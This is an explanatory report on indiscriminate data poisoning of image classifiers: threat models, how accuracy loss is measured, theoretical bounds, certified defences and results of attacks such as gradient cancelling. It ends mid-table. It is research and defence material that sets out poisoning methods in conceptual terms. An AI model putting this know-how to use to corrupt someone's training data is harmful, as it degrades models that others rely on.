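# Indiscriminate Data Poisoning of Image Classifiers: How Much Accuracy Is Lost, and Under What Conditions

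## What indiscriminate poisoning is and how its damage is measured

Indiscriminate data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model's training data to make the model perform worse overall. An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, and this kind of poisoning makes it mislabel more new pictures in general, not just those the attacker has singled out. Many papers call it availability poisoning, and *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) treats the two names as interchangeable. Published accuracy losses for ordinary deep networks range from a fraction of a percentage point to a drop to the level of random guessing. Most of this variation comes from how much power the experimenters gave the attacker, and some of the rest from how they measured the damage.

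### Training, testing and the three kinds of poisoning

A modern image classifier is a neural network, which computes its output using adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Training from scratch starts with random weights. The network computes a score for every class from a training image, a loss function measures the mismatch between those scores and the correct label as a single number, and an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to lower that number. This repeats over successive batches of images. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and a typical run lasts from a few dozen to a few hundred epochs. Most practitioners also randomly crop, shift or mirror the images during training, which is called augmentation. Standard training means this procedure with no measure against poisoning.

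After training, the user runs the network on test images that were not used in training. The fraction it labels correctly is the test accuracy. If this is high enough, the user assumes the network will do equally well on other images and deploys it. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the usual routine, but notes that some users download a network someone else has trained and briefly adjust it on their own images, which is called fine-tuning, and others hand the whole job to an outside company.

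Poisoning alters a network's training images but not the test images. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the error rate on test images of every kind. Targeted poisoning causes the network to mislabel one or a few particular images while still classifying the rest correctly. Backdoor poisoning causes the network to misclassify any input that contains a trigger, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign, and to behave normally otherwise.

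Indiscriminate poisoning is therefore the least stealthy of the three in one respect, because a victim who has clean test images will see the damage in a routine accuracy check. Cinà and colleagues say this is why few such attacks target outsourced training, where the customer tests the network on delivery. The victim may still not identify the cause, since bad labels, too little data or a badly chosen training schedule could equally produce a poor classifier. Even a victim who suspects the data may have no other data to train on.

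### What the attacker may do

The attacker's power depends on whether they may only add images or also change existing ones, how many images they may add or change, how visible the tampering may be, and how much they know about the victim.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) distinguishes attacks that add images to the training set from attacks that change the images already in it. This distinction matters most for the size of the reported losses. In an added-data attack, the attacker cannot alter the victim's clean training set but contributes extra images, for instance by sending them to someone who compiles datasets or by posting them on websites for a scraper to collect. In a whole-set perturbation, the attacker makes small changes to every training image, and the resulting images are called unlearnable examples.

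Lu and colleagues consider whole-set perturbation the less realistic of the two as an attack, because the attacker must already have broken into the victim's database. It makes more sense as a defense. For example, a photographer who wants to publish pictures that people can enjoy but nobody can usefully train on controls all of her own images before release. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such techniques, therefore calls the person who perturbs the images the protector and the person who trains on them the adversary. It adds that the protector cannot revise the perturbation once the pictures are published, while the adversary can process them in any way.

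Both settings have a compact mathematical form. Write D for the clean training set, P for the poisoned images, V for a set of clean held-out images that stands in for the unknown test set, and L for the loss. The added-data attacker looks for the P that solves

maximise L(V, w\*), where w\* is the set of weights that minimises L(D ∪ P, w).

In the inner problem, the victim trains a network on clean and poisoned images together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poisoned images P to make the trained network fail on clean images. This is hard because P affects the outcome only through the trained weights w\*, so checking the exact effect of any change to P would require training the network again. For whole-set perturbation, the inner loss becomes L(P, w), where P now contains every training image plus a small change. Lu and colleagues call this difference "seemingly minor", but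 it removes the clean set D from the victim's problem, leaving no unaltered images to learn from.

Visibility has two parts, pixels and labels. Attackers usually limit changes to pixels with a pixel bound (δ), the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. The most common bound is 8/255, which lets a pixel with the value 120 on a scale from 0 to 255 end up anywhere from 112 to 128. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) uses this bound for most of its poisons because earlier work had found such changes imperceptible to people. Within the bound, the attacker may give each image its own perturbation (sample-wise) or add the same pattern to all images of a class (class-wise). Class-wise patterns tie the perturbation directly to the label, which makes them easy for a network to learn and, presumably, easier for a person looking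 for them to find.

The crudest attack changes the labels, so that a picture of a dog enters the training set labeled as a parrot. A clean-label attack keeps the label that a human would give and changes only the picture, though the change to the pixels need not be small. The attack of Lu and colleagues, for example, keeps all labels but sets no explicit bound on the perturbation, although its pictures look much like the originals when the victim is a neural network. The letter ε stands for the amount of poison in some papers and for the pixel bound in others.

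Last comes knowledge. Lu and colleagues sort attackers into three grades:

- With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the training data, the test data, the victim's network design and the training procedure.
- A training-only attacker has all of these except the test data.
- A training-data-only attacker has the images and labels and nothing else, and can do little beyond flipping labels.

Their own experiments assume the middle grade, because test data are often proprietary. An attacker who does not know the victim's network can still train a substitute, called a surrogate model, on similar data, craft the poison against it, and hope that the poison also works on the victim's network. For security research, the fully informed attacker is the informative worst case. Zhang and colleagues argue that surrogate results are what matter to a photographer who wants to protect her pictures, because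 she can rarely inspect the system that will process them.

### Poison ratio and poison share

Papers report the amount of poison in two ways that look alike. The poison ratio (ε) is the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean ones. The poison share (λ) is the number of poisoned images divided by the size of the whole training set, clean and poisoned together. For added data,

λ = ε / (1 + ε), and the other way round, ε = λ / (1 − λ).

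The ratio and the share are nearly equal at small values but differ widely at large ones. A 3% ratio on a clean set of 35,000 images means 1,050 extra images, which make up 2.9% of the enlarged set. A 100% ratio is only a 50% share, and an 80% share requires a 400% ratio. Adding images can never bring the share to 100%. The attacker would have to perturb the whole training set instead. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) treats unlearnable examples as this special case, λ = 1.

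Papers do not all use the same terms. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) uses "poisoning ratio" for what this report calls the share. Its 100% therefore means that every image in the dataset is poisoned, whereas a 100% ratio for added data means that half the images are.

Two experiments with the same share of poisoned images can leave the victim with very different amounts of clean data. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images. An attacker who alters 80% of them leaves 10,000 clean images. An attacker who instead adds poisoned images until they make up 80% of the training set has to supply 200,000 of them, and all 50,000 clean images remain.

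### Three ways to read one loss

Accuracy loss is test accuracy after clean training minus test accuracy after poisoned training, in percentage points. In one experiment by Lu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with a 3% poison ratio, the test accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used network, fell from 94.95% to 89.41%, a loss of 5.54 points.

The same result sounds worse as a change in the error rate. Before the attack the network mislabelled 5.05% of the test images and afterwards 10.59%, or about 1,059 pictures out of 10,000 where it had been 505. Errors have roughly doubled. It sounds milder as a fraction of the distance to chance. With ten equally common classes, blind guessing gets 10% right, so the clean network stood 84.95 points above chance, and the attack removed 6.5% of that lead. (There is also a fourth number in circulation, the relative fall in accuracy, which is 5.8% here and easy to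 confuse with percentage points.)

The choice among these readings can change which network looks most vulnerable, and none of them is the single correct one. The following table applies all three to results that Lu and colleagues obtained at the same 3% ratio. The small convolutional networks are image classifiers with only a few layers, and MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Loss in points | Error rate multiplied by | Share of distance to chance |
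|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% → 89.41% | 5.54 | 2.1 | 6.5% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% → 65.15% | 4.29 | 1.1 | 7.2% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% → 98.02% | 1.11 | 2.3 | 1.2% |

ResNet-18 is damaged most when measured in percentage points, the MNIST network when measured by error rate, and the small CIFAR-10 network when measured by distance to chance. Error rates suit applications where each mistake does harm. Distance to chance is better for judging whether an attack has made a classifier useless, and it puts datasets with 10 and 200 classes on a roughly common scale. Nearly all papers report percentage points, which are fine as long as the clean accuracy is given alongside them.

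Poisoning can push accuracy below chance. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on one poisoned version of CIFAR-10, and its accuracy was 8.15%, below the 10% expected from guessing. A network that scores below chance has learned something from the training images that leads it to wrong answers.

### Retraining, random seeds and the choice of epoch

Accuracy loss is the difference in test accuracy between two training runs, and the measurement is reliable only if the runs are closely matched. Lu and colleagues first train a network on clean data and record its test accuracy. They then craft the poison and train a new network from scratch on the clean and poisoned images, using the same settings as before. The new network is necessary because many attack algorithms update a working copy of the victim's network together with the poison, and the accuracy of this copy may differ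 from that of a network trained from scratch on the finished images. The settings must match because a network trained for fewer steps tends to be less accurate anyway, and the comparison could wrongly attribute that loss to the attack.

Accuracy also varies with the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the images, so two clean runs with different seeds end at slightly different accuracies. Lu and colleagues start every run in their 2023 paper from the same seed, which makes comparisons between attacks fairer but doesn't show how much the result would change with another seed. In 2022 they had repeated their main attack on CIFAR-10 three times and found a spread of only 0.03 points around the loss of 5.54. The same set of results lists a loss of 0.16 points from flipped labels, or 16 of 10,000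 test images, with no spread given. On MNIST, one of the rival attacks appeared to raise a network's accuracy by 0.42 points, so a single-run loss of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence of any damage.

The spread between runs can be far larger outside image classification. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 8 points across five random initialisations of a small quantum classifier, enough to hide any effect that flipping 5% or 10% of the attack labels had on overall accuracy.

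The epoch at which accuracy is measured can matter more than all of this. With some poisons, test accuracy climbs for a few epochs, while the network learns from the real content of the pictures, and then collapses. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on many poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and recorded both the final and the highest test accuracy. One poison peaked at 57.30% at epoch 8 and ended at 8.15%, so a victim who stopped at the peak would have kept a network about seven times as accurate as the final one. Another peaked at 33.77% and ended at 32.83%. The first poison is much stronger when judged by final accuracy but weaker when judged by peak accuracy.

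Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recommend peak accuracy, since sensible practitioners keep the best version of a network and not the last one. The argument is good, but peak accuracy is closer to the best a victim could hope for than to what a victim will get. It is the highest test accuracy across epochs, and a real victim has to choose the epoch using other held-out images. If those images come from the same poisoned collection, they carry the same perturbations, and accuracy on them may keep rising while accuracy on clean images falls.

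"Highest accuracy" also does not always mean the same thing. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) takes the maximum over four training schedules with initial learning rates (the size of each weight adjustment) from 0.1 down to 0.0001, which is more generous to the victim than taking the best epoch of a single run. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues found that poisoning and backdoor results are highly sensitive to such details of the test. In the benchmark *APBench* (2023), Tianrui Qin and colleagues try to address this problem for availability poisoning by running attacks and defences under common perturbation limits and training settings.

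### The standard test beds

Almost all the evidence comes from a handful of public datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training / test images | Typical clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 92% (logistic regression), 99% (small convolutional network) |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 69% (small convolutional network), 95% (ResNet-18) |
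| CIFAR-100 | Small colour photographs, finer categories | 100 | 50,000 / 10,000 | Roughly 75–78% (ResNet-18) |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers | 10 | 73,257 / 26,032 | About 96% (ResNet-18) |
| TinyImageNet | Reduced photographs from ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 67% (ResNet-34) |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes | 100 | Up to 130,000 / 5,000 | Depends on the classes chosen |

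Lu and colleagues measured the accuracies for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet in their two papers. Those for CIFAR-100 and SVHN are rough values for ordinary training. The name ImageNet-100 covers more than one version of the dataset. According to the code page of *APBench*, the ready-made version offered there differs slightly in size from one cut directly from the full ImageNet.

Logistic regression, the simplest classifier in use, multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. Its loss function is convex, meaning it has a single valley, so an attacker can work out fairly precisely how the lowest point will shift when the data change. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, which makes the shift harder to work out. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image to detect edges, textures and shapes, and the small ones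 in poisoning experiments have two or three layers of these filters. VGG networks stack many more such layers in sequence. ResNets add connections that skip over layers, which makes deep networks easier to train; the number in ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 is the number of layers. In a DenseNet, each layer within a block receives the output of all the earlier layers in that block. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence every other.

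Older experiments often used only part of a dataset, such as the 1s and 7s from MNIST, or 1,000 of its training images. Such results do not scale up well. Lu and colleagues held the poison ratio at 3% and found that two earlier attacks did less damage as the training set grew. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still works on a small scale, testing simple models such as logistic regression on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing pictures.

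Part of the reason is the amount of computation required. Lu and colleagues needed 162 hours on eight graphics processors to craft the poison behind the 5.54-point loss on ResNet-18, for a dataset of images only 32 pixels wide. They said that poisoning larger datasets such as ImageNet with their method still takes a lot of computation.

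## What theory says about the amount of poison needed

An experiment with one attack measures the damage that attack did, and a better attack might do more with the same number of images. A proof can cover every attack, but only under assumptions that real neural networks often don't meet.

### The malicious-noise bound

The oldest result predates deep learning and applies to labelled examples of any kind. In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model now known as malicious noise. Each training example is clean with probability 1 − λ, and with probability λ it comes from an adversary. The adversary knows the correct rule, the data distribution and the internal state of the learning algorithm, and may submit anything at all. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that under this noise no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below

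λ / (1 − λ),

however much data and computing power it has. For added data this expression is just the poison ratio ε. An attacker who adds 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones rules out any guarantee of an error below 3%. (Kearns and Li use the letter ε for the error itself, so their formula looks different.)

The proof uses four kinds of object, A, B, C and D, and two candidate rules. Under rule 1, A and B are positive while C and D are negative. Under rule 2, B and C are positive while A and D are negative. The rules disagree only about A and C. Suppose rule 1 is correct and the clean positive examples are 90 Bs and 10 As. The adversary adds 10 Cs with a positive label. If instead rule 2 is correct and the clean positives are 90 Bs and 10 Cs, the adversary adds 10 As. The learner sees the same 110 positive examples in both cases, and the adversary can make the negatives match in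 the same way. The learner therefore can't tell which rule is correct, and however it labels A and C, under one of the two rules it will mislabel a tenth of the clean positives or a tenth of the clean negatives. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

The adversary's freedom to choose the examples is essential here, because random label errors are much easier to tolerate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach arbitrarily high accuracy as long as the rate of random flips stays a fixed margin below one half.

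The bound is a lower limit on the error that the best possible learner can guarantee on data constructed for the proof, so it does not cap the loss from 3% poison at about 3 points. A real network's error can be lower than the bound, partly because ordinary datasets such as MNIST were not constructed to make two rules indistinguishable. The small convolutional network that Lu and colleagues attacked at a 3% ratio mislabelled only 1.98% of MNIST test digits. The error can also be higher, because standard training is not the best possible learner. Their ResNet-18 lost 5.54 points at the same ratio, and the theorem does not rule out a loss of 50.

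Kearns and Li also give an upper bound on the error. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements on a large enough sample will, with high probability, achieve any target error rate above 4λ, which would cap the error at roughly 12% for a 3% share of poison. But the result requires that some available rule fit all the clean data perfectly, and finding the rule with the fewest disagreements may take an exhaustive search. Network training instead minimises a smooth loss, in which a single extreme example can weigh far more than one mistake.

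### When retraining can arrive at bad weights

Lu and colleagues (2023) studied a narrower problem, which allows a much more precise answer. The attacker first picks a bad set of weights w, called the target parameters. They asked whether retraining on clean and poisoned images together can settle at w, and how much poison that takes.

The answer depends on gradients. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The optimiser moves the weights against the average gradient and can only come to rest where this average is zero. Write g(μ) for the average gradient of the clean images at w, and g(ν) for that of the poisoned images. Then w is reachable only if

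(1 − λ) g(μ) + λ g(ν) = 0, or equivalently g(ν) = −g(μ) / ε.

The poison's average gradient has to point exactly opposite to the clean one and be 1/ε times as long. At a 3% ratio, that is 33 times as long. (Searching for images that achieve this is the attack known as gradient cancelling.)

Whether such images exist depends on the loss function. In ordinary least-squares regression, a point far enough away can produce a gradient of any size, so any ratio above zero will do. Logistic regression is different. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let x̃ stand for the label times the features. The loss on one point is log(1 + exp(−w·x̃)). Call t = w·x̃ the margin, which is positive when the model labels the point correctly. The gradient is then −x̃ / (1 + exp(t)). Taking the inner product of the cancelling condition with w gives

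⟨w, g(μ)⟩ = ε × (average of t / (1 + exp(t)) over the poison).

The expression t / (1 + exp(t)) has a maximum. It climbs until t is about 1.278 and then sinks back towards zero, because a point that the model already labels correctly and confidently has almost no effect on the weights. The maximum is W(1/e) ≈ 0.278, where W is Lambert's function: W(a) is the number v for which v·exp(v) = a. The attacker therefore needs

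ε ≥ τ = max(⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / W(1/e), 0).

If the amount of poison is below τ, no poison can make the gradient of the training loss zero at w. At or above τ, some poison can, provided there is no limit on the feature values. Because the logistic loss is convex, training to convergence will then end at w.

Lu and colleagues checked this on a toy dataset of 200 points in the plane, with target weights that misclassify every point. Their attack cut accuracy from 100% to zero only once the ratio reached τ. The results were similar but less clear-cut on a ten-dimensional dataset and on the 1s and 7s from MNIST. The attack needed somewhat more than τ as the dimension grew, probably because the search for the poison became harder.

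With c classes the weights form a matrix M, the clean gradient a matrix G(μ), and the threshold becomes

τ(c) = max(⟨M, G(μ)⟩ / W((c − 1)/e), 0).

The divisor is 0.278 for two classes, about 1.10 for ten and about 3.15 for 200, so for the same inner product, the threshold is lower when there are more classes. With more than two classes, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the full requirement is an equation between c × c matrices and the formula uses only the sum of the diagonal entries.

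For their published thresholds, Lu and colleagues use the two-class value τ(2) even for datasets with 10 or 200 classes, because they found it more indicative of what their attack could do. The proof supports only the lower value, though τ(2) is a reasonable rule of thumb. The table gives both values, and its last column rescales the published thresholds by the correct divisor. Lu and colleagues obtained the target weights by altering a trained network directly.

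| Model and dataset | Loss at the target weights, in points | τ(2), as reported | τ(c), proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 115% | 29% |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 20.03 | 248% | 63% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 98% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 129% | 33% |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 108% | 10% |

For neural networks, even a ratio above τ may not be enough. The threshold applies to the last layer, which is a linear classifier, but the same poisoned images must also cancel the gradient of the earlier layers' weights. The attacker can control the features only by changing pixels, and there may be no image that produces the features the attack needs. A zero gradient at the attacker's target weights is also weaker evidence that training will end there than it is in logistic regression. The loss of a network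 has many points with zero gradient, some of them unstable, and training from a random start may settle at a different one.

The threshold also applies to only one set of target weights, while a real attacker could use any weights that perform badly. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the model less confident, which lowers τ. When Lu and colleagues halved their target weights, τ(2) fell from 115% to 54% for logistic regression and from 98% to 42% for the small convolutional network. The attacker also does not have to reach the target exactly. At a 3% ratio, far below either threshold for ResNet-18, gradient cancelling still lowered that network's accuracy by 13.73 points.

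### How far away the poison may lie

A one-dimensional example shows the role of the feature values. Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts the sign of w times x, and label times feature equals 1 for every clean point, so points at 1 have the label +1 and points at −1 have the label −1. Any positive w labels every point correctly and any negative w labels every point wrongly, so the targets w = −1 and w = −0.01 both give zero accuracy.

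For w = −1, the clean gradient is −1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = −0.731, its product with w is 0.731, and τ = 0.731 / 0.278 ≈ 2.6. The attacker therefore needs about 2,600 poisoned points for 1,000 clean ones, placed at x̃ ≈ −1.28, where the margin is 1.278.

When w = −0.01, the clean gradient is −0.5025, the product is 0.005025, and τ is 0.018, so about 18 poisoned points per 1,000 are enough. But with such a small weight, a margin of 1.278 requires x̃ ≈ −128, which is 128 times as large in magnitude as anything in the clean data.

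Suppose the victim rejects any feature outside the range from −1 to 1. The attacker's best option is then to put every poisoned point at x̃ = −1. At w = −0.01 the gradient of such a point is 0.4975, so cancelling the clean gradient takes a ratio of 0.5025 / 0.4975, or about 101%. The range limit therefore raises the number of poisoned points needed for zero accuracy from 18 to 1,010. For w = −1 it raises the ratio only from 2.63 to 2.72. With this limit, the required ratio is exp(|w|) for any target between −1.278 and 0. This is always above 1, so the attacker needs more poisoned points than there are clean ones.

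Without a range limit, no ratio is safe in this example. As w approaches zero from below, τ also shrinks towards zero, and the attacker can use fewer points by placing them further out. A limit on feature values can therefore protect a model better than a limit on the number of poisoned examples.

Limiting the range of values has a less clear-cut effect on images than on a single number, because small contributions from hundreds of pixels can add up to a large margin even if each pixel stays in range. But the effect is still large. Lu and colleagues ran their attack on MNIST with and without clipping the poisoned images to the range of the clean ones. Without clipping, a 10% poison ratio lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 63.83 points and that of the small convolutional network by 20.10. With clipping, the losses were 28.99 and 13.32 points, even though the poison ratio was 100%.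 Ordinary image files impose a similar limit, because their pixel values have a fixed range.

### Guarantees from many small models

Since the threshold depends on the target, it gives a defender no ratio below which accuracy is safe. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained a guarantee by changing how the victim trains. Their method works as follows:

1. A fixed formula assigns each training image to one of k parts. For images they use the sum of the pixel values, divided by k, and take the remainder. The assignment of an image depends on that image alone.
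2. The victim trains k separate networks, one on each part.
3. For a new picture, every network votes for a class and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one training image changes one part, and so one network and at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The prediction is therefore safe against additions and removals totaling up to half the gap, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Suppose 700 of 1,200 networks vote for "7" and 300 for "1", and ties go to the lower digit. After 199 changes the vote is 501 to 499 at worst, but the 200th could produce a tie that "1" wins, so the certificate is 199. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one image and adding another.

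Certified accuracy is the fraction of test images that the vote labels correctly and that are certified against an attack of a given size. Levine and Feizi summarise it by the number of changes at which it falls to 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes at which certified accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
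| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |

The guarantee is useful on MNIST, where it covers 448 images, or 0.75% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 it covers nine images, or 0.018%, and requires a classifier that is only 70% accurate before any attack. Splitting the training set into more parts allows larger voting margins but leaves each network with fewer images, and on CIFAR-10 the networks get worse too quickly for the larger margins to compensate. With 1,000 parts, the vote is wrong on more than half the clean test images, so certified accuracy is below 50% for every attack size.

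Results are much better if the attacker can only change labels. The images are then trustworthy, so every network can learn visual features from all of them, and only the labels have to be split into separate parts. With 1,000 parts, this variant labelled 89.02% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and tolerated 392 flipped labels for half of the test images. The weaker results on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can also change images therefore come largely from each network having to learn visual features from a few hundred images.

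These certificates are pessimistic about indiscriminate poisoning in one respect, because they allow the attacker to use the whole budget on each test image separately, with a different poison for each. An indiscriminate attacker has to damage all predictions with the same set of poisoned images. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) lists a method for addressing this gap, hash bagging, which aims at robustness for many test images collectively.

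*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the scheme by using each image to train several networks, in a fixed pattern, and obtains stronger certificates. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit. If a task needs n clean examples for accurate prediction, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Splitting the data into parts of size n gives N/n votes. If the conjecture is true, both methods are therefore within a constant factor of the best possible, provided that the networks learn from as few examples as possible. Further progress would then have to come mostly from networks that need less data.

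Lu and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST against gradient cancelling at a 0.8% ratio, chosen to match the median certificate. The attack lowered the small convolutional network's accuracy by 2.77 points without the defence and by 1.66 points with the defence using 1,200 parts. However, the defence itself lowered clean accuracy from 99.13% to 95.53%, or 3.6 points, which is more than the undefended network lost to the attack. The following table shows each system's clean accuracy minus its loss to the attack.

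| Model | No defence: clean → attacked | 1,200 parts: clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% → 84.10% | 91.33% → 86.65% |
| Fully connected network | 98.04% → 95.79% | 94.65% → 93.36% |
| Small convolutional network | 99.13% → 96.36% | 95.53% → 93.87% |

Under this attack, the defence improved accuracy only for logistic regression, and both neural networks would have been more accurate without it. The defence might still be worthwhile against a stronger attack, since its certificate holds for those too. But the certified accuracy for the convolutional network was 47.22%, about half the defended system's measured accuracy under attack. The true worst-case accuracy lies somewhere between these two figures, and testing a single attack can't establish where.

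### A ceiling for unlearnable examples

Deep Partition Aggregation gives no guarantee when the attacker has altered every training image, because every vote then comes from a model trained on poisoned data. The useful guarantee in this case is also an upper bound on accuracy rather than a lower bound, since a photographer who perturbs her pictures wants to know the highest accuracy anyone could get by training on them.

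Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, define this maximum over all the weights that any training method might produce. They acknowledge that nobody can compute it, and certify a smaller quantity instead. They train a surrogate, a ResNet-18, on the perturbed images, make 1,000 copies of it, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight of every copy. They then measure each copy's accuracy on clean test images. The certificate is essentially a high percentile of these 1,000 accuracies, with a margin for sampling error.

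A parameter η extends the result to noise centred somewhere other than the surrogate. If the centre may lie up to a distance η away, the bound that holds with probability q comes from the percentile

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With q = 0.9, σ = 0.8 and η = 1, this is the 99.4th percentile. The guarantee then reads: draw the weights at random from a Gaussian of spread 0.8 whose centre is within a distance of 1 from the surrogate, and with a probability of at least 90% the accuracy on the test set will not exceed the certificate.

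At these settings, perturbations designed to lower the certificate brought it to 13.72% on CIFAR-10, 1.52% on CIFAR-100 and 1.61% on 100 classes of ImageNet, compared with 10%, 1% and 1% for random guessing. These certificates apply to a known test set. For unseen images from the same source, Wang and colleagues add about 5 percentage points when they certify with 5,000 test images.

However, a statement about 90% of the random draws needn't hold for trained networks. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so nearly all random draws with σ = 0.25 land about 830 units from the centre. Wang and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on their perturbed CIFAR-10 and found that corresponding weights in different runs differed with a standard deviation of 0.01. They take this as a sign that ordinary retraining stays within the certified set. But a difference of 0.01 per weight implies a distance of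 roughly 33 between two runs, far more than η = 1 and far less than 830. Such networks lie in a region where the random draws almost never land.

Their recovery experiment shows that the concern is practical. They took a surrogate trained on an older kind of unlearnable CIFAR-10, whose certificate at η = 1 was 9.02%, and fine-tuned it on a fifth of the clean training images. Accuracy rose from below 15% to nearly 60%, even though they kept the weights within a distance of 2 of their starting values. When they fine-tuned on the test images themselves, to see what was possible within that distance, accuracy exceeded 85%. Accurate networks therefore existed very near the surrogate, but adding random noise had not produced them. The surrogate trained on the new perturbations resisted the same fine-tuning much better, with accuracy rising from 10.68% to 12.98%, or 15.31% in the best case. This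 is good evidence for the new perturbations, but it comes from an attack rather than from the certificate.

A ResNet-50 or a DenseNet-121 has a different set of weights from a ResNet-18 surrogate, so the distance between them isn't defined, and Wang and colleagues could only test such networks empirically. All their experiments use class-wise perturbations, because surrogates trained with a separate perturbation for each image did not converge well.

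## Experiments that add a small share of poisoned images

Researchers have attacked simple classifiers by adding poisoned images since at least 2012, but their methods barely affected neural networks. Two attacks from the University of Waterloo did more damage, lowering ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by the 5.54 points (2022) and 13.73 points (2023) already mentioned, both at a 3% poison ratio. A later re-test by another group puts the second figure in doubt.

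### Differentiating through the victim's training

An attacker who adds data faces a two-level problem that economists call a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, knowing that a follower will then choose its own best response. Here the attacker leads by releasing the poisoned images P, and the victim follows by training on them together with the clean set D. The attacker wants the resulting weights w\* to have a high loss L(V, w\*) on the clean held-out images V.

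The usual way to adapt an image to some purpose is to compute how a loss changes with each pixel and adjust the pixels accordingly. This fails here because a poisoned pixel affects the held-out loss only through the trained weights, so with the weights held fixed the derivative is zero. Write f for the training loss L(D ∪ P, w). If training ends at a minimum of f, the derivative that the attacker needs is

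dL/dP = −(∂²f/∂P∂w) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(V, w\*),

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the weights. The factor on the right gives the direction in which the weights have to move to raise the held-out loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for how firmly the training data hold the weights in place, and the factor on the left for how strongly each poisoned pixel pushes on them.

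Suppose the victim fits a single number w to 99 clean values and one poisoned value x by minimising half the sum of the squared distances. The best w is the average of all 100 values. The Hessian is 100 and the mixed derivative is −1, so according to the formula, moving x by 1 moves w by 1/100. With 999 clean values, it would move w by 1/1,000.

For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, the Hessian has about 120 trillion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Attacks on neural networks differ mainly in how they avoid storing and inverting the full matrix.

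### Early attacks and the size of the training set

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked support vector machines, an older type of classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest gap on either side. The loss of these classifiers is convex, so they could compute the derivative exactly from the conditions that hold at the minimum. They crafted the poisoned images one at a time. They used a training set of 100 images in their experiments on the digits 1 and 7, according to Lu and colleagues.

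In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues introduced the back-gradient attack, which also works on neural networks. It runs a limited number of training steps and differentiates through them, rather than solving the victim's training problem exactly. The attack worked well on a subset of MNIST with 1,000 training images.

When Lu and colleagues ran the same code on the full MNIST dataset at a 3% ratio, the attack cost a small convolutional network 0.09 points, or nine more mistakes in 10,000 test images. They compared it with several other attacks:

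| Attack | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Small convolutional network | Hours to attack the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Min-max | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 | 63 |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 246 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 2,153 |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 75 |

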